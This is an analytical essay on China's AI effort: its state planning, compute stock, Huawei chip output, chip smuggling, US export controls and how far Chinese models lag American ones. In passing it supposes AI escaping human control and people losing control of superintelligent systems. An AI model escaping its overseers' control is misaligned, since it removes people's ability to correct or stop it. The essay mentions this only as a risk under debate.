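# China's scale and speed in AI, and whether a fast state-led race changes the risk

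## The claim about China's AI and the background to it

China and the United States are the two countries where well-funded companies are competing to build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. American companies have the strongest models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Many people in American politics and the AI industry nonetheless treat China as a special kind of rival. They argue that its size, its speed and its government's involvement make competition with it a source of added danger in AI development.

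The argument usually travels in a short form. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, set down the version that comes up in conversations about AI safety: America has to slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, it can't do so unless China does, China won't, and so America can't. That leaves a good deal unstated. Written out at length, the argument runs roughly like this:

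1. China's AI effort is unusually large.
2. It moves unusually fast, both in building stronger models and in putting them to use.
3. The Chinese state steers it.
4. Size, speed and steering create a race with the United States, or sharpen one that already existed.
5. The race raises the risk of catastrophe through what writers on AI call race dynamics: each side fears that the other will arrive first, so it moves faster and spends less on safety.
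6. State control makes that risk worse (a government can order speed and hide accidents) or better (it can order a halt).
7. State control also makes an agreement to slow down harder or easier to reach.

One can accept some of these steps and reject others. A country could put AI into factories quickly and on a large scale without trying to beat anyone. Race dynamics don't require China, since two American companies can race each other, so the Chinese part of the argument has to rest on what a second country and its government add. People also disagree about who started the race. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who don't both aim to contain China.

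The fullest recent statement of the chain is Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Anthropic develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It argues that if Chinese labs catch up, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before taking sensible precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. To prevent this, it wants tighter controls on chips to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Four months later, however, its chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies slow the rate at which models improve. Coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments was the last and probably hardest of his three steps. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the same month that a moratorium would make America lose its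 edge over China.

Much the same premises can therefore support staying ahead, slowing down or refusing to slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, grants that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear which capabilities China would lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in a model would turn into military domination. The prospects for agreement are also uncertain. In November 2026 President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found little further detail in China's record of the meeting.

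### Where the argument came from

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Under the plan, China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020 and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it was to lead the world in some AI technologies, and the industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with an industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also called for using AI in military command, war simulation and weapons.

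The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top specialists. It also said that China had masses of data and a huge demand for applications, a combination it called the country's "unique advantage". One of the plan's four basic principles was "market-dominant", meaning that companies were to take the main part in choosing technologies and setting product standards. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes a private sector already full of self-driving projects and chatbot start-ups when the plan appeared, so the government did not start the boom.

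A year later, in September 2018, Kai-Fu Lee used similar material to make a forecast in his book *AI Superpowers*. Lee is a computer scientist who had run Google's operations in China before becoming a venture capitalist there. He argued that researchers had already made the big discovery, deep learning, and that everyone had access to the same algorithms, so the remaining work was to apply it. In this "age of implementation", he thought, large numbers of competent engineers with a lot of data mattered more than brilliant researchers. Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review AI superpowers* (2020) lists the four things Lee thought a country needed: tenacious entrepreneurs, abundant data, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive policy environment. He rated China's advantage in data highest, because the country had more than 800 million internet users, who ran more of their lives through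 their phones than Americans did. Chandler's *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (2018) summarises his conclusion as China overtaking the United States within a decade. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reports a talk at New York University in which Lee said it might take as little as two years. Speed was also part of his case, and in a later interview with Project Syndicate he described the Chinese attitude as "pro-tech, pro-experimentation, and pro-speed".

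In *Review of AI Superpowers*, the economist Preston McAfee, who had worked at Google and Microsoft, questioned the claim about data, arguing that two companies hold China's payment records and that the American card company Visa handles transactions on a similar scale. If the Chinese market is as peculiar as Lee says, data from it should be nearly useless for services elsewhere. The two-year forecast also proved wrong. When the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became clear that China had fallen behind. Language models of that kind learn largely from text on the public internet, so records of phone payments and food deliveries help very little.

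The race in Lee's book was a commercial one, over products such as face recognition, translation and delivery apps. According to McAfee, Lee thought general intelligence in machines might be centuries away. People who use his four advantages to argue about superintelligence are therefore applying them to a contest he did not have in mind.

DeepSeek, a small company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as leading American models. On 27 January the share price of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, fell almost 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value, as Kahn reported in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (2025). Commentators compared the release to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957. MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US* compared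 DeepSeek's stated cost of under $5.6 million with $1 billion that OpenAI had spent on training. The comparison was uneven, because OpenAI's figure covered several versions of ChatGPT, while DeepSeek's covered a single training run and left out the research behind it. Trump called the release a "wake-up call", although Fortune (2025) also quotes him describing cheaper AI as "a positive". Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that people new to the subject had missed a long-running fall in costs and mistook one more step in it for a Chinese miracle.

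The episode did change beliefs in both countries. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, write that Chinese leaders appeared surprised by their developers' success and newly confident after it, and that Americans had to drop the assumption that China could only trail far behind.

### How companies make a frontier model

Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. They train it to predict the next fragment of a word in a text, adjusting the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. After trillions of predictions, the network can continue almost any text sensibly and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge. It is not yet much use as an assistant, so people compare its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. *The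 three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) credits this step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, with making ChatGPT possible. More recently, developers have added extensive training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which produces "reasoning" models that work through a problem before replying.

All of this takes compute, the chips and processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Anthropic attributes most of the past gains in capability simply to using more of it. A shortage of chips limits training, and it also limits the experiments researchers use to find better methods and the number of answers a model can give users once it is in service.

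Models learn from data. People matter because a long training run can fail in many ways, and because a team that finds a more efficient method gets more out of the same chips. Electricity limits how many chips a company can run, since chips in a data centre draw power around the clock. In Anthropic's assessment, Chinese labs have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap, abundant energy, but are short of chips and money. The chip shortage is partly due to US restrictions, in place since October 2022, on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

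A company behind the frontier can save some of this effort through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can also build on an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. Several Chinese companies publish their models' parameters, which spreads their work quickly but leaves them no way to recall it.

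### The authorities and the companies

"China" in this argument refers to many offices and firms that often compete with one another. The State Council sets national plans under the direction of the Communist Party's leadership, and the ministries then write their own. A few months after the 2017 document, for example, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year plan with concrete measures of progress. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) provides an English version of that plan.

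The Ministry of Science and Technology led on AI at first. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, overtook it by writing rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, chiefly to control what people see online. After ChatGPT's release, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained influence because the government wanted growth. It was the second of seven bodies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the internet regulator. The Carnegie researchers explain that the order of signatures is one measure of rank in Chinese government. The Ministry of Commerce handles trade in technology, including China's own export controls.

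Chinese provinces and cities offer subsidies and build research parks to attract companies away from each other. They also turn Beijing's slogans into local numerical targets. Liaoning, an old industrial province in the north-east, for example, aims to have a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027.

Seven companies come up often. DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models) and Zhipu (maker of GLM) are young firms founded to build AI. Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud provider, develops the Qwen models. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, and runs the chatbot Doubao. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, builds its own models and has invested in DeepSeek. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, matters mostly for its AI chips, the main Chinese substitute for Nvidia's.

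### Four meanings of "state-led"

People who call Chinese AI state-led may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

People who call China's AI effort state-led may mean that the government sets targets. It names a goal and a date, as it did in 2017 and again with AI Plus, its 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy. It leaves others to work out how to get there. Officials learn from the targets what their superiors want, but a company that ignores one may face no penalty.

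They may mean money from subsidies, public contracts and state investment funds. The Carnegie researchers report that officials set up an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and that these reached inland regions where private investors rarely went.

Ownership is a stronger claim, because shares or a board seat can carry a vote on what the company does. People easily confuse ownership with funding, and DeepSeek is an example. *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), published in October by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, relays a report from The Information, *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, that state investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan in the company's second funding round, up from 2% in the first. Company registry records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026)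 confirm that two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, are among the investors. The 27% is a share of the money raised in that round, not of the company or its votes. After the first round, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, was still firmly in charge, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

The Chinese government can control companies without owning shares in them. Developers have to file generative AI services with the internet regulator, which accepted 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024. In 2020 the government halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, at the last minute, and it later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The Carnegie researchers also cite reports that officials in DeepSeek's home province screen its potential investors and that some of its staff have handed in their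 passports.

Targets and money mostly push companies to go faster. To make them stop, Beijing would have to withhold permission, so a long list of subsidies doesn't show that it could enforce a slowdown.

### What a country can race for

Anthropic itself warns against reading "race" to mean a contest with a single finishing line. A country might compete for at least three different prizes.

One is economic use, where countries compete over diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, government and households. A country with slightly weaker models can still do better if its factories and hospitals adopt them sooner. Coming second is not a disaster, because both countries end up richer.

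Military advantage is relative, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Seeking it can also create a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Better AI for missile defence could plausibly do this, because the country that built it would feel safer while its rival began to doubt its own deterrent.

The last prize is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. The meaning of winning it depends on what people already believe about the technology, and Amadori and colleagues sort those beliefs into three doctrines. In the "dominance" doctrine, AI takes over AI research, a small lead grows until nobody can catch up, and the leader can disarm everyone else. In the "extinction" doctrine, people lose control of the system no matter who builds it, so the race has no winner. In the "replacement"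 doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the balance of power, so the race is an ordinary industrial one with large stakes.

A lead of a few months is therefore either decisive, worthless or merely profitable, and most of the heated arguments come from people who think it is decisive. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that the pressure on the two countries to keep racing is real, but he doubts superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage". He said specialists in nuclear security find the idea hard to accept. A government and its companies may also have different goals. Sheehan thinks Xi sees AI as a way to improve many industries, while Liang repeatedly told DeepSeek's investors in May 2026 that he is pursuing artificial general intelligence, a machine able to match people at all kinds of tasks.

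## How large China's AI effort is

The argument starts from the claim that China's AI effort is unusually large, which is true by some measures and not others. China generates more electricity than the United States and has more internet users and a bigger manufacturing sector, but it has far fewer AI chips and invests much less. A company building frontier models needs all of these, so a surplus of one can only partly make up for a shortage of another.

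### Chips and total compute

AI chips differ so much in computing power that analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the number Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip can do. The unit can mislead because it ignores memory and software. For example, Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within US export rules and sold about 1.5 million of them to China before April 2025. Each counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but it may be better than an H100 at running a finished model because it moves data in and out of memory so fast.

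The most complete public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which covers chips inside China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
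| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same total. The two analysts compared results only after both had finished. Their total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had produced worldwide.

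Other counts are lower because they leave more out. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, presents a database in which Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. That figure excludes smuggled chips and, because it counts only what companies own, chips they rent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

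The Chinese government publishes its own total for computing capacity, in exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). It reported 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, the second-largest capacity in the world according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Officials have given two figures for the end of June 2026. The industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops (CCTV News, *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots*, 2026), while the director of a state data institute told an industry fair that the total was 2,400 (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

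China's official total of 1,590 exaflops is no higher than ChinaTalk's outside estimate of the chips inside China. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit calculations a second and half as many at 16 bits, so the official total comes to 0.8 million H100-equivalents if officials counted 8-bit calculations, or 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones. ChinaTalk's three categories of chips add up to 1.8 million. Some newspapers have taken the official numbers as signs of a hidden stock of compute. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared an earlier ministry figure with the Top500 list of supercomputers, which covers only machines whose owners submit results and ranks them on far more precise arithmetic than AI needs. Some compute could still be missing from both the official total and ChinaTalk's estimate. Staff at the Federal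 Reserve (2026) treat their own count of Chinese systems as a lower bound because it includes only verified systems.

### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, which puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a deliberately generous assumption that Huawei will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

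The immediate obstacle is memory. A leading AI chip has stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside its processor to keep it supplied with data, and Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make it in quantity. Before US controls on this memory took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms bought up more than 10 million foreign stacks, and Epoch expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. Its breakdown of Huawei's 1.5 million chips shows how much depends on improvisation:

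- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory.
- 430,000 use the foreign stockpile or memory that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The processors are also hard to make. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures them, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits because of American and allied export controls. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the process Nvidia is moving to. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip. Its Taiwanese rival TSMC takes about three months for comparable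 work.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship a system of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch considers this the area where Huawei competes best, but the chip counts overstate its advantage. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can reach any other at full speed, while data crossing Huawei's larger system passes through shared links that can get congested. Huawei's software is also years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

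At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months. It also admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). In Epoch's most optimistic scenario for 2030, China expands its memory production eighteenfold. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

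### Licensed, smuggled and rented chips

US restrictions on chip sales to China have changed several times since October 2022. The first version set limits on how fast chips calculate and how fast they exchange data. Nvidia reduced the data exchange speed and sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the original chips. A year later the US banned those as well, and Nvidia turned to the much weaker H20. In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

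Something similar has happened with the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip that Washington now licenses for sale to China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Part of the reason is that Chinese officials want to protect their own chip industry and worry about the security of American hardware. Companies must tell the Chinese government how many H200s they want and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) gives a possible national limit of under 200,000. By August ByteDance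 and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The 20,000 delivered by August therefore add about 2% to what Huawei makes in a year, and the full 200,000 would add 23%. That would be useful, but it is much less than smugglers have probably brought in.

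Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Epoch used two methods. It first added up the quantities in cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000, and scaled up the total on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. It then estimated how many dealers operate in China's grey market and how many chips each one sells. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Nobody knows the detection rate, so the 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

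Two cases make up most of the documented volume of diverted chips. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. In the second, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation in the US and Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, warns that public records almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips. Trade statistics suggest the same, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

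A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in Malaysia, and until recently US rules generally allowed this. Chips rented abroad are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict these rentals. Overseas data centres with customers headquartered in China and other embargoed countries now have to identify who is using their chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences. Data centres and exporters must also check whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence.

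If the rule cut off every rented chip, China's total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's count. The loss for training might be smaller. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant data centres for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. A reader commented on the article that China's limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The Commerce Department evidently thinks training is the main use, since its stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips.

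### Why chips are the limiting input

The useful capacity of a country's AI hardware is roughly the number of chips, times the performance of each, times the share of the time they are in use. Applied to Epoch's estimates for 2026, with the same assumed rate of use for both companies, the sum looks like this:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
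| Share of time in use (assumed) | 70% | 70% |
| Useful capacity, H100-equivalents | 0.62 million | 16 million |

Using existing hardware more fully can't close a gap of that size. If Huawei's customers kept every chip busy all the time, which nobody manages in practice, their capacity would rise to 0.88 million, and Nvidia's customers would still have 18 times as much. China's industry ministry says the country's computing facilities use 71.4% of their racks, so filling every rack would add at most 40% to the national total.

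Chinese AI chips are inefficient, so whether a company can afford to run them depends on electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to put China's share of AI compute at about 11% when measured by power consumption. That is twice its share when measured by calculations, so a Chinese company needs roughly double the electricity for the same work.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power capacity and construction and equipment costs of $6.4 billion. Running the computers at full power for a year would use about 1.5 terawatt-hours, which would cost $150 million at an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The buildings and equipment cost nearly $1.3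 billion a year when spread over five years. Halving the price of electricity would lower the combined annual cost by only about 5%.

China could probably power a fleet as large as Nvidia's. It would need 39 million of Huawei's average chips to match Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. At Horinger's efficiency, they would draw about 48 gigawatts, or 420 terawatt-hours a year. That is about 4% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China generates annually, which is more than twice what the United States generates. But Huawei is making 1.5 million chips this year, and cheap power doesn't help it make the other 37.5 million. Abundant electricity would help an American company more, because it can buy the chips but may then have to wait for a grid connection.

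The bottleneck within chipmaking will probably move away from memory supply. In 2026, Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, so more memory will help Huawei less than the expansion of Chinese memory factories suggests. The outlook is somewhat better for running models than for training them, since running often depends more on memory speed. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output using Chinese memory would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

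### Money

Most of the money in AI goes into chips and data centres. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The United States gets 72% of the compute, so most of that spending presumably happens there too. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would bring in around $236 billion at $40,000 each, the price Epoch uses for a current model.

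Government spending is harder to compare, because Beijing publishes little and the two countries define AI differently. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, published by the security research company Recorded Future in May 2025, puts US federal spending on civilian AI research at $2.8 billion for the 2025 budget year. It estimates, with low confidence, that China's central government spent roughly the same, several billion dollars. Chinese "guidance funds", which combine public and private capital, invest about another $16 billion a year in companies with some connection to AI. The Chinese state therefore probably puts more money into AI than the American one, but this makes little difference to the total, because American companies alone planned to spend over $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, 20 times as much as the guidance funds.

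Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they depend on investors or a parent company's profits. Investors are willing to fund them. DeepSeek's second funding round, for example, raised about $16 billion, as much as all the guidance funds invest in a year. Chinese AI companies could raise more money and still have trouble buying good chips.

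### Researchers and data

China comes closest to the United States in research. Recorded Future counted papers at NeurIPS, one of the main academic conferences on AI, from 2021 to 2024. Tsinghua University had 643, more than any other institution, and Peking University came second with 458. Huawei was sixth and Tencent seventh. State-owned companies barely appeared; China Telecom had two papers. Tsinghua's staff and graduates also founded several of China's best-known AI start-ups, including Moonshot and Zhipu.

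Conference paper counts are an imperfect guide to who can build a frontier model, because frontier companies keep much of their best work private and researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Recorded Future judged that the United States still had the stronger pool of researchers, thanks to immigration and its elite universities, but that this advantage was shrinking and mattered less than before. It also warned that American cuts to science funding and action against foreign students could undermine that lead.

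The same analysts thought the United States probably had better access to high-quality training data, and that companies in both countries drew on what their users post. The Chinese government values the country's "data industry" at 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025. That figure includes software sales, such as those of AI applications, so it doesn't measure how much text or video a company could use to train a model.

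### Users, factories and robots

China had 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025. According to GMT8 Press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026), 457 million people used AI to answer questions, 288 million to make images or video and 184 million as an assistant in daily life. The first group alone is larger than the population of the United States. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would greatly overstate the number of people.

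Users give a developer feedback and, if they pay, revenue. Serving them also uses chips, so a huge free audience is partly a burden for companies that are short of chips.

The industry ministry says more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers have adopted AI. That figure excludes small firms, and it may count a factory with one camera checking for defects the same as one that has reorganised production. The ministry also says Chinese companies make nearly 70% of the four-legged robots sold worldwide, a real lead in a small market. It says China has developed more than 400 humanoid robots, over half the world total, but that figure counts product types, whether or not they are mass-produced. China's advantage in ordinary industrial robots is better established, since its factories have in recent years installed about as many as the rest of the world combined, or more. This gives Chinese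 companies places to use AI and a chance to collect data on physical work, but neither helps much in training a frontier language model.

The ministry's figure of 10 billion downloads for Chinese open-weight models has the same weakness, because one company can download a model hundreds of times as its servers restart.

### How distinctive the size is

Much of the size of China's AI effort comes from its population. The 457 million people there who ask AI questions are about a third of its 1.4 billion people. But China is short of chips. On Epoch's customs-based shares, the United States has about 7 times as much AI compute as China, and about 30 times as much per person.

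China compares just as poorly with single companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China's Horinger site has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By June 2026 China had 52 computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. A centre with 10,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips would have the computing power of about 3,400 Nvidia H100s.

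The effort looks larger when planned construction is included. According to one report, Horinger will eventually grow to 50 buildings, but that expansion is unconfirmed, and satellite images from August 2026 suggested that three buildings had AI chips in operation. Epoch expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

China is nonetheless far ahead of every country except the United States. Europe 2031 assumes China will have about 15% of the world's compute in 2031, three times Europe's share. Training a single model also takes only a small part of a country's compute. If Chinese companies could pool their chips, even the low estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents would exceed the capacity of Colossus 2. They can't easily do so, because the chips are of many kinds, belong to competing firms and are in dozens of places, some abroad.

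## How fast Chinese AI advances and spreads

Chinese companies have stayed within months of their American rivals despite having far fewer chips. People who call China fast may mean this, or that Chinese companies release new models often, or that Chinese people and firms adopt AI quickly. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can release a model every month without getting closer to the frontier, and a country can have excellent models that its factories don't use.

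### How to measure a lag

The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in an American model and its appearance in a Chinese one. To measure it, researchers run every model on the same test. For each Chinese model, they find the first American model that scored as high and measure the time between the two releases. They average these times over many models to get the lag for a period.

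OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI found no Chinese model that beat it until May 2024, a lag of 14 months. Epoch measures the lag with its own Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and counts how long ago the best American model was at the same level, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and never fell below four.

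Measuring the lag every day gives a longer average than measuring it only when models are released. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every six months, each two months behind. The lag is two months on release days but five months when averaged over every day, because it grows from two months to eight before the next release brings it down again.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag by release dates. He counts the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with the same score on the Progress Index, a scale from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, to the day the open model's weights were published. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Counting to 3 December instead gives a lag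 of 93 days, though neither model had changed. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, and counting to that date would cut the lag to 52 days.

Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, and so about three months behind Kimi.

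### Why the estimates differ

Several people have measured how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb applied the look-back method to Artificial Analysis's other ranking, the Intelligence Index, and got 2.2 months. The model was also about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to publish. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated about eight months.

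CAISI borrows its method, item response theory, from the people who design school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro came out at 800, close to OpenAI's eight-month-old GPT-5. The newer GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260, which gives it about 14 times V4 Pro's odds on the same task. The individual tests show where that difference comes from:

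| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Repairing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 46% | 79% |
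| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |

Companies can train toward a public test, deliberately or by leaving its questions in their training data, and this probably explains some of the pattern. The easier tests also hide differences between the top models, because a better model and a worse one can both score 96%. The hacking puzzles are public, yet V4 Pro does very badly on them, so the secrecy of the questions can't explain the whole pattern. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 tests and puts open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

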